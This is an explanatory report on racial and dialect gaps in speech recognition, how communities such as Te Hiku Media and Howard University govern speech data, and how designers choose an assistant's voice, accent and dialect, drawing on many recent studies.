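In the best-known measurement, from March 2020, Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford transcribed interviews using speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems processed sound rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies'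 disclosures, classes this as a risk that the companies disclosed neither before nor after the study.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but the gap remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine. The most accurate recogniser, a version of Qwen3-ASR, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 2.8% of White speakers'.

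The ratio between the two groups' error rates was therefore about three, compared with just under two in 2020. A Black user of this recogniser would still encounter far fewer errors than in 2020, and for somebody asking about medication, the number of errors matters more than the ratio. But the two studies are not directly comparable, because short prompts read aloud are easier to recognise than interviews.

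Recognisers made different errors with other accents. Whisper-large-v3, a popular recogniser from OpenAI, had a 19% error rate on Indian-accented English, slightly worse than the much smaller Whisper-small. About half of its errors were added words. It also turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a fluent sentence that an assistant would have no obvious reason to question.

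Pauses can also cause errors. When Ginjala and colleagues added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate on African accents rose about fourfold, while its rate on Canadian accents barely changed. The same errors could occur when an older person pauses to remember the name of a medicine.

Shrinking a speech recogniser can widen the gap in error rates between groups of speakers, even when the overall rate improves. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) shrank a recogniser by removing layers. After the first cut, the overall error rate improved from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. After the deepest cut, the rate for Black speakers reached 51%, compared with 26.5% for Asian speakers. The offline assistants that people in Ocean View wanted would probably need a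 small recogniser, so their developers should check the error rate for each group after shrinking it.

Sometimes a team can reduce recognition errors just by changing supplier. In 2022, Scott and colleagues tested four commercial recognisers on people reading word lists. Amazon's had a 9% error rate for African American speakers, and Google's had 26%. Google's rate for white speakers was 16%, so switching to Amazon would have helped these African American speakers more than Google closing its racial gap. The study had only four speakers in each group and the products have changed since, but a team can run a similar comparison on a few hours of local speech before asking a community for hundreds.

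### How much speech a team needs

If no existing recogniser works well enough, the team can take one and train it further on local recordings. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, describes how Madden and colleagues did this for Jamaican Patois. A large version of Whisper got 89% of words wrong without extra training. A smaller version, trained on a collection of about 42 hours of Patois, got 30% wrong. Madden and colleagues also worked out a formula for the error rate:

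WER = 158.06 × *M*^−0.255 × *D*^−0.269

*M* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training speech. Doubling the speech multiplies the error rate by 2^−0.269, a cut of about 17%. Halving the error rate takes about 13 times as much speech. The first few dozen hours therefore help a great deal, and each later improvement requires more speech from the community.

The South African results fit this pattern. Marivate and colleagues trained Whisper on 50 hours and then on 250 hours of speech in each of seven languages. The Patois formula predicts that five times as much speech will cut errors by 35%. The actual cuts ranged from 21% in Tshivenda to 49% in Xitsonga and averaged 33%.

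The kind of speech collected also matters. A recogniser trained on an older South African collection of read-aloud speech had an error rate of 14% on that collection but 71% on Swivuriso, which includes people answering open questions. A recogniser trained on Swivuriso had error rates of 24% on Swivuriso and 29% on the older collection. Swivuriso is also much larger, so spontaneous speech may not explain the whole difference.

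Marivate and colleagues' most striking result was in Setswana, where the error rate fell from 223% to 13% after training. The starting figure was high because Whisper tends to output words nobody said when a language is rare in its training data. But none of the Setswana recordings came from anyone aged 60 or over, so the 13% figure is weak evidence of how accurately the recogniser would transcribe a clinic's older patients.

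### The Aboriginal English project

About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, which differs from standard Australian English in pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. Google has a project with the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English. Hutchinson and colleagues, who work on the project, acknowledge that Google funded it and set its goal, so Indigenous people did not fully control its purpose. They also say that there is little research on what speakers want. Some might prefer to switch to standard English with a machine if that gets the job done faster.

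The university already had relationships with Aboriginal communities, and Google thought it better to work through these than to build its own. Before they secured the funding, the researchers asked Aboriginal scholars in education, linguistics and language revitalisation to form an advisory committee. The committee helped shape the prompts and advises on how to govern the data. It was involved early enough to have a chance to influence the plan, but its role is advisory.

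Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned company, designed the picture prompts that the project used instead of open yarning. Indigenous staff led by the Nyungar researcher Glenys Collard were to check the recordings and erase any taboo cultural material, Indigenous knowledge, and stories about specific people, places, trauma or loss.

This protects contributors, but people also talk about loss and trauma when they are ill, and a recogniser trained without such speech may do worse on a health line. The team's caution still seems right for recordings that may become public. A clinic that needs sensitive speech could collect a smaller set under stricter rules and keep it private.

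Contributors can record at home, which Hutchinson and colleagues consider more comfortable than a university or corporate office. Nervous speakers may switch to standard English, which would leave the team with recordings of the wrong dialect. The project covers south-west Western Australia, the Pilbara, Queensland and Alice Springs to capture regional differences.

Spelling was harder to settle, because Aboriginal English has no standard written form. People write "Nyungar", "Noongar" or "Nyoongar", and some deliberately write "Blak" for "Black". An Indigenous team collected 776 YouTube videos, about 111 hours, to use as examples when drafting transcription rules. Under these rules, transcribers keep words from ancestral languages and add an English translation. They also keep expressions such as "unna" that speakers attach to a remark.

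Ordinary scoring would undo some of this work. "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are both accepted names for the same people of the Sydney region, but word error rate counts swapping them as a mistake. Counting wrong characters instead would treat that harmless difference the same as confusing "Kukatja" with "Kukatj", the names of two unrelated language varieties. The team plans to build a list of accepted spellings into its scoring, and to ask community members how closely a transcript should follow what a person said. Closeness matters most when people will read the transcript. An assistant can convert "Blak" into whatever its search function needs, but a message to a cousin should keep the sender's way of speaking.

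Hutchinson and colleagues describe the payment as equitable and designed for safety and convenience, but give no amount. Google does not own the recordings but will use them. The team expects to release them openly, subject to further advice from the committee.

The university also negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, which was added to the contract with Google in November 2023. The clause commits both sides to agree on how far Australian protocols for such property should apply, which leaves the most important terms to later negotiation. The project had no speech recognition results when Hutchinson and colleagues described it in 2025.

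### Who controls the recordings

Te Hiku Media in northern New Zealand gives a community much more control. The charity runs a Māori radio station and develops language technology, and five iwi (tribes) own it collectively, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2024).

To build a Māori speech recogniser, Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at its station. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku wanted the elders' support, and it wanted their voices because the recogniser would have to transcribe speech like theirs. It then needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. A public campaign signed up more than 2,500 people in ten days, and they read over 200,000 phrases.

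Te Hiku collected these recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku connects guardianship with Māori self-determination and control over data. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists the licence's principles, which include building Māori capability and returning benefits to the community that supplied the data. Other programs can use Te Hiku's speech tools through an online interface without receiving the recordings. The licence for this interface bans surveillance, tracking and building Māori language collections (Kukutai, 2024).

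Te Hiku has to follow conditions too. RNZ's 2024 terms for its access to old broadcasts ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed. They also required a review of how well the tools handled dialect and names no longer in use.

*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the recogniser is 92% accurate, and cites *Time* magazine for the claim that it outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies. Without an earlier figure, we cannot tell how much the campaign improved accuracy. But the result shows that a community organisation can build a good recogniser without handing its recordings to a large company.

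Project Elevate Black Voices began in 2023. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, owns the project's speech recordings and licenses them. Google contributed money, research and infrastructure, and obtained a licence to use them commercially.

The team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed culture, technology and AI. Howard University reports that people could ask "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy" before deciding whether to sign up for three weeks of recording. The project collected more than 600 hours of African American English from 32 states. Howard released the first version of the dataset only to historically Black colleges and universities and will consider other users later.

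Ownership lets Howard turn away other companies. Its influence over Google depends on the terms of Google's licence, which neither partner's announcement sets out.

Several recent African speech collections are led locally but open to almost everyone. *WAXAL* (2026) describes how five African partners led speech collection between 2021 and 2024, kept full ownership of the data and agreed to make it openly available. Developers of large speech recognisers also fund such work. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, whose developers supported African Next Voices, the project that includes Swivuriso.

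Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about pay in *AfriVoices-KE*. They collected about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages from nearly 4,700 people, who earned roughly $16 for each hour that passed quality checks. In a pilot, people read about 350 sentences in an hour of raw audio, but an hour of approved speech required 800 to 1,000 sentences. At that rate, readers earned about $6 to $7 per hour of raw recording. The researchers say all their rates were above Kenya's minimum wage.

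Many contributors disliked giving the identity and phone numbers needed for payment, and some expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Respected local people helped recruit contributors, who then received support through WhatsApp groups. The app failed on some older, cheaper phones, which excluded people who may have needed the money most. Nearly two-thirds of contributors had been to college or university.

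By contrast, the 205 Zambian students who recorded speech for *AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) were volunteers, although the project paid its two translators. The students recorded about 28 hours of Bemba and Nyanja for testing speech recognisers. One recogniser got 25% of characters wrong for native speakers of Nyanja and 51% for other speakers. Background noise may have raised both figures, but the gap is a concern for a clinic in a multilingual city, where many callers will be using their second language.

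| Project | Who controls the recordings | Who may use them | Pay for speakers | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal English | Google does not own them; an Indigenous committee advises | Google, and probably the public later | "Equitable", no amount given | No results yet |
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku, on behalf of five iwi | Only for the benefit of Māori | No amount given | 92% accuracy, no earlier figure |
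| Elevate Black Voices | Howard University | Google, and historically Black institutions | No amount given | No results given |
| AfriVoices-KE | The Kenyan project team | Anyone who fills in a request form | About $16 per approved hour | No results given |
| Swivuriso | The South African project team | Anyone who credits the project | Varied by language, no amount given | Errors fell in all seven languages |

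The clearest gain comes from an openly available collection, but this does not mean that openness improved recognition. Marivate and colleagues trained recognisers and published the scores, and the other projects could do the same while keeping their recordings private. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) points out that including people in a speech collection is not the same as serving them. A project should therefore measure whether the finished product recognises its own contributors' speech better.

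### The CARE principles and open release

Carroll and colleagues published the CARE principles for Indigenous data in 2020. Applied to speech, the four principles mean roughly this:

- **Collective benefit:** The community as a whole should gain, for instance from a recogniser its members can use.
- **Authority to control:** The community decides who may use the recordings and for what.
- **Responsibility:** Those who use the recordings must show how their work supports the community.
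- **Ethics:** People's rights and wellbeing come first, both during collection and in later uses.

The Aboriginal English project aims to follow CARE as well as the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two are compatible because accessible data need not be open to everyone. For example, a public catalogue can describe a set of recordings and include instructions for requesting permission to use them.

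A fully open licence is harder to reconcile with authority to control. Swivuriso and AfriVoices-KE both use CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit the source. AfriVoices-KE, from Kenya, also bans using the data for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation, and Swivuriso, from South Africa, restricts voice cloning. The licence contains no such limits, so it is doubtful whether either team could enforce them.

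The case for open release is still strong. Marivate and colleagues point out that researchers in poorer countries struggle to access restricted data. Large companies can pay for their own recordings, so a restriction meant to keep them out may mainly hurt a local start-up. But Marivate and colleagues are uneasy about the licence they chose, because standard open terms can undermine a community's ownership and do little to protect Indigenous knowledge.

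One alternative, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, so that richer users can give something back. Another, the Esethu licence, puts licensing income into new recordings and local jobs. Esethu's first collection has only nine hours of speech, so it is not yet clear whether the licence can fund a collection as large as Swivuriso.

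No licence can easily undo a release, because by the time a contributor withdraws consent, other people will already have copied the recordings and trained recognisers on them. A community that is unsure can start with restricted access and open it up later, as Howard may do. *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, from CODI, a coalition that promotes a multilingual internet, helps communities work out which data each kind of tool needs, so that they do not have to hand over more than that.

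### Better recognition and surveillance

A speech recogniser that can transcribe a dialect on a clinic's telephone line can also transcribe it on a recorded prison call. Poor recognition makes thousands of hours of such calls harder to search. People who record their speech to improve a health assistant may therefore help the police, an employer or an immigration office to monitor their neighbours.

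One reply is that bad recognition offers poor protection, because anyone can still use the software, and the transcripts will contain things people never said. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that such errors in surveillance and policing can affect people's safety. This is a good argument where agencies already rely on automatic transcripts. But accurate transcripts make it worthwhile to monitor many more people, so overall surveillance could grow even if there are fewer false accusations per call.

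Others rely on licences, such as Te Hiku's, which bans surveillance. A ban gives the owner grounds to cut off a user who breaks it, at least when the recogniser runs on the owner's servers. The ban is much weaker once the recordings are public, because the owner may never find out who downloaded them or why.

The objection is also weaker where existing recognisers work well. The best one in Ginjala and colleagues' test already gets more than 90% of Black Americans' words right when they read aloud, so the remaining errors give speakers of African American English little privacy, and they still have to repeat themselves to their phones. Speakers of a small language that no recogniser supports have more privacy to lose, and the first large public collection could permanently end it. They may reasonably choose a recogniser that runs only on their own devices, or none at all, so the team should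 ask them what they want before making the first recording.

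## Choosing the assistant's voice, accent and dialect

People may want an assistant to understand their dialect without wanting it to answer in that dialect. Turkish speakers who listened to an automated eye-clinic call in London asked for a caller that spoke standard Istanbul Turkish but could understand regional dialects. In Ocean View, by contrast, participants designed an app that would speak Afrikaaps. A team cannot tell how an assistant should sound from how the community speaks, so it has to ask, and it helps to ask about one feature at a time.

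### Speaker, accent and grammar

"Should the assistant sound like us?" is really three questions. Sutton, Foulkes and colleagues (2019), in *Voice as a Design Material*, distinguish speech, the sounds people make, from language, the words and sentences those sounds carry. They also distinguish an accent, which a group of people share, from voice quality, which is how one person habitually uses their voice. Some people have a creaky voice, for instance, whatever their accent. A team designing an assistant therefore has three choices to make:

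| Choice | At the imagined clinic | How the team can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose voice it is | A retired bus driver from the district, or a young actor | Pick another synthetic voice, or record someone new |
| How strong the accent is | "Test" with or without its final "t" | Pick another speaker, or give the same speaker different directions |
| Grammar and vocabulary | "Are you often dizzy?" or "Do you be dizzy?" | Rewrite the language model's instructions |

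A text chatbot has a dialect but no voice or accent. A spoken assistant has all three, and they can vary separately. For example, a Black newsreader may use standard grammar throughout and still have an accent that other Black Americans recognise.

No accent is neutral. Sutton and colleagues point out that everyone has an accent, and that "standard" accents owe their prestige to the social classes that used them and to the broadcasters and schools that spread them. In a British survey they cite, people rated the Birmingham accent the least attractive of 34. In an experiment, older British listeners found bomb threats more threatening in a Northern Irish accent, but younger listeners did not, perhaps because they were too young to remember the IRA's bombings of the 1970s and 1980s. A voice that sounds friendly to a 25-year-old designer may not sound friendly to a 70-year-old patient, so the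 team needs listeners close in age to the people who will use the assistant.

### How IBM chose a speaker

*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM project to make a professional synthetic voice that people would recognise as African American. Apple had added two African American voices to Siri in April 2021, but most professional American voices still sounded White.

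The team auditioned 16 men and three women at a New York studio. The advertisement asked for actors who were native speakers of African American English and would read general standard English in the manner of Black newsreaders. Each actor had 15 minutes to read two short dialogues, a narration and eight separate sentences. The researchers then cut the list to 11 for technical and practical reasons.

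In September 2022, 17 African American employees of a large IT company compared the 11 voices in three focus groups. The researchers had recruited them through a company Slack channel and did not pay them. Participants first discussed their hopes and fears for the project. They then individually answered six questions about each voice, saw the combined scores and agreed on a ranking. The first two groups each heard half of the actors, and the third compared the best from both. The final choice was a woman's voice.

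From the discussions, Pinhanez and colleagues drew five guidelines:

- Involve African Americans in every part of the project.
- Recognise how hard it is for one voice to represent the variety of African American speech.
- Avoid stereotypes and "Ebonics", the participants' word for heavy dialect.
- Expect other Americans to have trouble recognising the voice as African American.
- Make sure that people use the voice properly and measure its success fairly.

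The participants also had four criteria for a good voice: how well it represented African Americans, how clear it was, how much empathy it expressed, and whether it suited customer service and tutoring. One summed up the difficulty of representation as "give us representation, but don't give us too much representation". Another asked whether the company would judge the project by how many people used the voice. The question matters because a company could hide a voice deep in a menu and then drop it for lack of demand.

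These participants had more influence than most, since they decided whose voice the system would use. But the researchers had chosen standard grammar and a professional manner before the first focus group met. The study also recorded a dislike of "Ebonics", but it is unclear how widely that dislike is shared. Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who were well-educated, middle-class IT staff, hardly represent African Americans as a whole. The older residents of Chicago and Detroit who avoided "fixin" when talking to a smart speaker might have made the same choice, or they might have welcomed hearing the word from an assistant.

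The actor, who knew what the recordings were for, spent 16 hours in the studio and produced about six hours of speech. The scripts were mostly customer-service conversations. The researchers gave her only broad directions and left nearly all pronunciation to her, to avoid pushing her towards a standard accent.

The researchers' next decision, to add 60 hours of standard English from four other speakers, none of them African American, may have had the opposite effect. They did this because a synthetic voice trained only on her recordings had faults in its pronunciation and rhythm. About 92% of the speech used to train the main part of the system therefore came from other people, though the last stage, which produces the sound itself, was trained only on her recordings.

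### Who heard a Black woman

The researchers tested the voice on American online workers, alongside a White woman's voice they had built with the same technology. Both voices spoke the same ten customer-service sentences. In one study, 300 people thought they were mainly judging how realistic the voices were, but also chose the speaker's likely race from a list. In the other, 270 people picked the best match from six synthetic faces, two Black, two White and two Asian.

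| Voice and test | Black | White | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American voice, race question | 27% | 62% | 10% |
| White voice, race question | 2% | 85% | 13% |
| African American voice, choice of face | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| White voice, choice of face | 4% | 91% | 5% |

Results varied widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. When asked directly, listeners judged the African American voice to be Black in 84% of ratings for one sentence and in only 11% for another. The two tests also gave different results for the same sentences. People chose a Black face only 29% of the time for the sentence that scored 84% on the race question, but 94% of the time for another that scored 15%.

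Each sentence had its own set of faces, and in that last case 84 of the 97 choices were for a single face. People may have been choosing an appealing face as much as matching a voice, so the direct question is probably better evidence. However, the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the respondents to that question, nearly all as suspected bots.

Finally, ten African American employees from the same pool as the focus groups listened to three samples. All ten agreed that the voice was distinctively African American, and on average they guessed that 79% of Americans would hear it that way. The researchers then told them that the figure was 18%, which is lower than the 27% in the published count, and asked for explanations. The participants blamed stereotypes, saying that other listeners expected slang and bad grammar from a Black speaker and took a polished voice to be White.

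### Prejudice or a diluted accent?

Pinhanez and colleagues favour the participants' explanation, although they say only that prejudice "possibly" affected the results. They also argue that no voice is likely to satisfy African Americans and also sound African American to the general public, because the public would recognise only a stereotype. This is a much bigger claim, and an experiment they cite gives some reason to doubt it. In that experiment, published by Purnell and colleagues in 1999, listeners identified a speaker's ethnicity about 70% of the time from the single word "hello". Because the word contains no grammar, the listeners must have relied on sound.

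The 60 hours of other people's speech could have weakened the sounds that listeners rely on. When the ten employees compared the synthetic voice with the actor's own recordings, one said that the developers "took a little bit of her Black away", though enough remained to recognise. The researchers had the actor's recordings and a version of the voice trained only on her speech. They could have checked this explanation by playing both to the general public, but they report no such test. If most people also thought the actor herself was White, the added speech could not be the main cause.

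The professional manner is another possible explanation. Several focus group members said that callers often assumed they were White, and one joked about deepening his voice, which the group called a James Earl Jones impression, when he wanted people to know he was Black. A listener who hears few clues to a speaker's race may guess the largest racial group. That guess still reflects an assumption about who works in customer service, but the listener need not believe that Black people speak badly.

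The two sets of listeners differed in more than race. The employees knew that the project was about an African American voice and gave their opinions in front of one another, while the online workers didn't know what the project was about or how the others had answered. A fairer comparison would have Black and White listeners judge the voice individually, without knowing its purpose.

The evidence so far suggests that the accent survived but became faint. People who knew what to listen for heard it every time. Strangers heard it in about a quarter of cases, and almost never heard it in the White voice.

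How much this matters depends on the listener. One of the ten employees argued that if Black people recognise the voice, "then we're good". That seems right for a clinic's telephone line, where only the callers hear the voice. The argument is less satisfactory for people who cannot speak and who use a synthetic voice to talk to strangers. Teleki and colleagues point out that listeners assign a race and region to such a voice whether or not its user identifies with it.

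### Three scripts about cancer screening

Unlike IBM's project, which varied the speaker but kept to standard grammar, a health project in Florida varied the dialect and used the same speaker throughout. Davis, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe in *From English to “Englishes”* how they prepared an animated health worker to encourage rural Black Americans to get screened for colorectal cancer. An earlier version had used standard English. Community advisers, physicians and grant reviewers had all read its script, but none had asked whether other kinds of English might suit the audience.

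The team wrote three versions:

- The standard version used standard grammar and pronunciation.
- The lighter version kept standard grammar but added pronunciations from African American English, such as dropping the "g" in "-ing".
- The fuller version added the dialect's grammar as well.

A White linguist who had not grown up with the dialect wrote the first drafts. The linguist decided how many dialect features to include using counts from recorded conversations with African Americans and from a published experiment, then found a recording of each feature in a public archive. A second linguist, a native speaker, corrected the drafts and wrote his own fuller version by ear. He was still working on his master's thesis and felt pressure as the only linguist on the team who spoke the dialect.

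Two professional actors, a man and a woman who had both grown up with African American English, read all three scripts. One had worked on earlier jobs where directors wanted someone to "sound Black" but gave no further guidance. For this project, the linguists annotated the scripts. The other actor worried at first about sounding like a caricature and discussed this with the linguists before recording.

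When an actor left out a planned feature, the team recorded the passage again. This kept the three versions distinct for an experiment, but it could make the speech less natural, since real speakers vary from sentence to sentence. The team also prioritised correct dialect features over rhythm and intonation. One of the IBM participants said that Black listeners had been "listening for texture, intonation, and inflections", so the team may have given the more important cue lower priority.

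The project's community advisory board had 12 members, including cancer survivors and people from churches, charities and local health organisations. They warned the team against "dumbed down" medical terms, such as "sugar" for "diabetes". They also expected a contrived voice to put people off, and asked whether patients would find a health worker less professional if it did not use standard English. Other people, including other African Americans, already judged board members as too Black or not Black enough.

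The board also saw advantages. Health professionals intimidate some patients, and community health workers already change how they speak to put people at ease. Members asked to review the scripts and recordings and agreed the project could continue.

The scientific review board was harder to persuade and approved the study only after two rounds. Its first reviewer doubted that African American English belonged in a health project. The board feared that the study would disrespect the dialect or spread stereotypes, and that it assumed all African Americans used or accepted the dialect.

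Davis and colleagues think they caused some of this trouble themselves. The White linguist had presented the idea to the community board, and two researchers who were not Black had presented it to the review board. Each board heard the recordings at a second meeting. Community members said the speech sounded like people they knew. The review board also met the whole team, including the Black researchers, and then approved the study, so nobody can tell whether meeting them or hearing the recordings made the difference. But playing a recording takes little effort, and it gives people something more definite to judge than the phrase "African American English", which evidently made both boards think of stereotypes.

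Davis and colleagues report only on the preparation. They do not yet know whether either dialect version would persuade more people to accept screening than standard English does.

### A local accent with standard grammar

Finch, Paek and colleagues compared accent and grammar on a very small scale in *Finding A Voice* (2025). They took 100 written conversations about subjects such as healthcare, shopping and education, and had language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English. University students who had grown up around the dialect and used it often then rated the results.

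Twelve students judged the written versions. The chatbot that used standard English scored best on every quality, and its lead was especially clear for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Heavy dialect scored worst. The models produced it largely by respelling words to imitate pronunciation, more than three times per reply on average. The researchers had asked for the language of a middle-aged African American woman, but students said most versions sounded like a young man.

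The results changed when eight students judged spoken versions. They rated an African American accent with standard grammar highest overall, ahead of a standard accent with the same words. They found the chatbot with this accent easier to communicate with and more like themselves, though a little less clear. A light dialect also made the chatbot seem warmer, but a heavy one again lowered its ratings.

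This fits what the IBM participants wanted, but it is weak support. The study used only one speaker for each accent, so the students may have preferred a particular person's voice rather than an accent. They also watched recorded conversations in which the human user had a standard American accent, so none of them heard an assistant respond to their own voice. The Florida recordings avoid the first problem because each actor speaks in all three versions.

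The technology has made such comparisons much easier. IBM needed 16 hours of studio time, whereas Finch and colleagues created their accented voice from a short clip of an interview. A team could now bring ten local voices to a design session and change them the same week. A team could also easily copy someone's voice without asking, so each speaker should agree to the particular assistant that will use their voice and the kinds of things it will say.

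### Dialect in written replies

A much larger experiment also found that many speakers of African American English prefer standard English from a chatbot, at least for factual questions. For *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who used the dialect. Participants watched two short videos full of easily missed details, then answered questions such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For each question they could accept an AI agent's suggestion or rely on their own memory. One agent wrote in standard English and the other in African American English.

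Among the roughly 400 people who noticed the intended difference, people trusted the standard agent more, were more satisfied with it and less frustrated by it, and accepted its suggestions slightly more often. Most of these differences were small. The gap in trust, for example, was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. The difference in stated preference between the agents was about twice as large.

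Some participants thought the dialect sounded forced, "like a joke". Some thought it was wrong for the task, and one praised the standard agent for sounding "like an actual AI". Others associated the dialect with poor education. One disliked the idea of an agent using it, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". A minority enjoyed it, including a participant who said the answers "felt more like me talking".

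Better writing might fix dialect that sounds forced, and a community author might satisfy the person who worried about who had programmed the assistant. Neither would help someone who wants plain answers from a machine. Basoah and colleagues did not tell participants that Black people had helped to check the phrases, so nobody knows whether telling them would have changed their ratings.

The results were more mixed when the researchers ran the same experiment with 487 people who used queer slang. These participants had no overall preference. The slang made the agent feel more like someone present in the conversation, but also more frustrating. One person enjoyed being called "diva", while another pointed out that even people who use the slang do not use it constantly.

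In both experiments, GPT-4 wrote the dialect phrases in advance and other members of each group checked them. The agents gave brief suggestions rather than holding a conversation, so the study provides little evidence about people who chat with a companion every evening.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how a language model should write in seven situations, including customer service, education, email and text messages. Participants could choose standard English always, African American English always, automatic adaptation to the user, a switch the user controls, or no preference.

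Most answers favoured standard English or a switch between it and dialect. People wanted standard English particularly for email, and were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages. These answers do not contradict the experiment with the videos, because people can want the option to use dialect without wanting it by default. But the respondents were imagining situations rather than using an assistant, and their average age was 34, so retired people planning a health line might answer differently.

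Sandoval and colleagues also asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages in which three language models, including GPT-4o mini, continued something a person had said or posted. On average, readers did not find most of the models' dialect mocking or offensive. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models could write the dialect about as authentically as people do.

Their scores could also mean that GPT-4o mini exaggerates the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers gave its continuations of interviews 1.18 for containing dialect features, and real speakers' own words only 0.18. When Llama 3 continued social media posts, readers leaned slightly towards calling its text mocking (0.14), but clearly rejected that description for the original posts (−0.79).

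The models also needed real examples of the dialect to copy. Without examples, they sometimes refused or went off topic. Newer models probably write dialect more fluently, but fluency alone does not ensure that they use it at the right times. A team can reduce the risk by having local people write sample answers and limiting the model to the level of dialect in those samples. It should also check answers to difficult questions, because a light tone that suits an answer about opening hours may sound flippant in a reply about cancer.

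### When users customise the voice

So far the main choice has been between a standard voice and one that resembles its users, but designers can also let people set the voice themselves. In *'No, not that voice again!'*, Pradhan, Erete and colleagues (2025) had older adults customise the human-like characteristics of a voice assistant. The participants associated stereotypes with a voice's age, gender and race, and had their own reasons for changing or keeping these characteristics.

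Customising a voice does not remove stereotypes, because users bring their own. Suppose a resident wants an older woman's voice because they think older women are patient. The facilitator can ask what a patient assistant would do, and may learn that it should wait longer before interrupting and repeat instructions without comment. The team can combine both behaviours with any voice. Pradhan and colleagues warn that designers' biases also enter the process and marginalise older people. A team that assumes every older person wants an elderly voice limits the choices it offers them.

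People may not want an assistant to resemble them in every respect. In an experiment with 401 people, *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023) compared an assistant whose personality was similar to the user's with one whose vocal personality the user could customise. Extroverts liked an extroverted assistant, but introverts had no particular preference. The assistant in the experiment gave out false information about COVID-19, which is a useful test for any voice project because a voice that makes people more trusting will also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

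The labels on a menu can mislead too. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) tested speech styles that the voice company ElevenLabs calls "flirt", "flirty" and "temptress". North American listeners more often described the male voices as dominant and the female voices as submissive and sexualised, even when the words were the same. Styles that a clinic is more likely to offer, such as "warm" or "friendly", might also come across differently in a man's and a woman's voice, so residents should hear every style in every voice on the menu.

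Customisation matters most to people who speak through a device. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in eight countries who use speech-generating devices. Most found their current voice good enough for practical purposes, but a majority found it hard to personalise. Non-binary people, transgender people and those born outside the United States were less satisfied with how well the voice matched their identity.

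Weinberg, who lost the ability to speak at 15, grew up in Argentina. The Spanish voices available at first were from Mexico or Spain, and "none of them sounded like anyone he knew". Speaking Spanish in the wrong accent made Weinberg feel like an outsider among friends.

Most people find it hard to describe a voice. Weinberg and colleagues built a tool that asks about a person's background and generates several voices, then interviewed six people about what they heard. In a design session for an assistant, residents could likewise react to sample voices, saying that one sounds too young or that another has an accent from the wrong part of the city, and the team could adjust them.

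A system update can change a carefully chosen voice. After Weinberg had spent a long time refining an Argentine voice, ElevenLabs updated its system and the accent began to change mid-sentence. A clinic that rents its voice from a company faces the same risk. It could keep recordings of the version residents chose, compare them with the output after each update, and ask its supplier for a version that will not change without notice.

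### Matching, a default or a choice

A team could make the assistant adapt to each caller's accent, give everyone the same voice, or let each person choose. The best option for accent may differ from the best option for grammar.

Automatically matching an assistant's accent to the user's could most help people who rarely hear their own accent from a machine. Pinhanez and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Tamagawa and colleagues in which people preferred healthcare robots that shared their accent. Finch and colleagues describe other research in which accented chatbots made a poor impression on the group they were meant for. Matching may therefore help some groups but not others, and good evidence about health assistants is scarce.

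Automatic matching also requires the assistant to guess who is calling. With the older Black people in Chicago and Detroit who flattened their speech for a smart speaker, it would have imitated the flattened speech. Someone with no connection to African American English might hear it from the clinic, and a Black caller who never uses it might reasonably wonder why the assistant had switched to it. The system would also infer a person's likely race or origin, which many callers would not want a clinic's supplier to record. For grammar, which is easy to exaggerate and which many people prefer in the standard form, automatic matching has little to recommend it at present.

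**One default voice** avoids the guessing and is easier to test. A standard accent suits callers who expect a clinic to sound formal, but Sutton and colleagues argue that the voices people hear from machines influence what they regard as normal or proper speech. Finch and colleagues suspect that users may prefer standard English partly because technology has always used it. If so, a team that relies only on current preferences will help to preserve them. That is a reason to let people hear alternatives for longer than a few minutes, but not to override anyone who still wants standard English.

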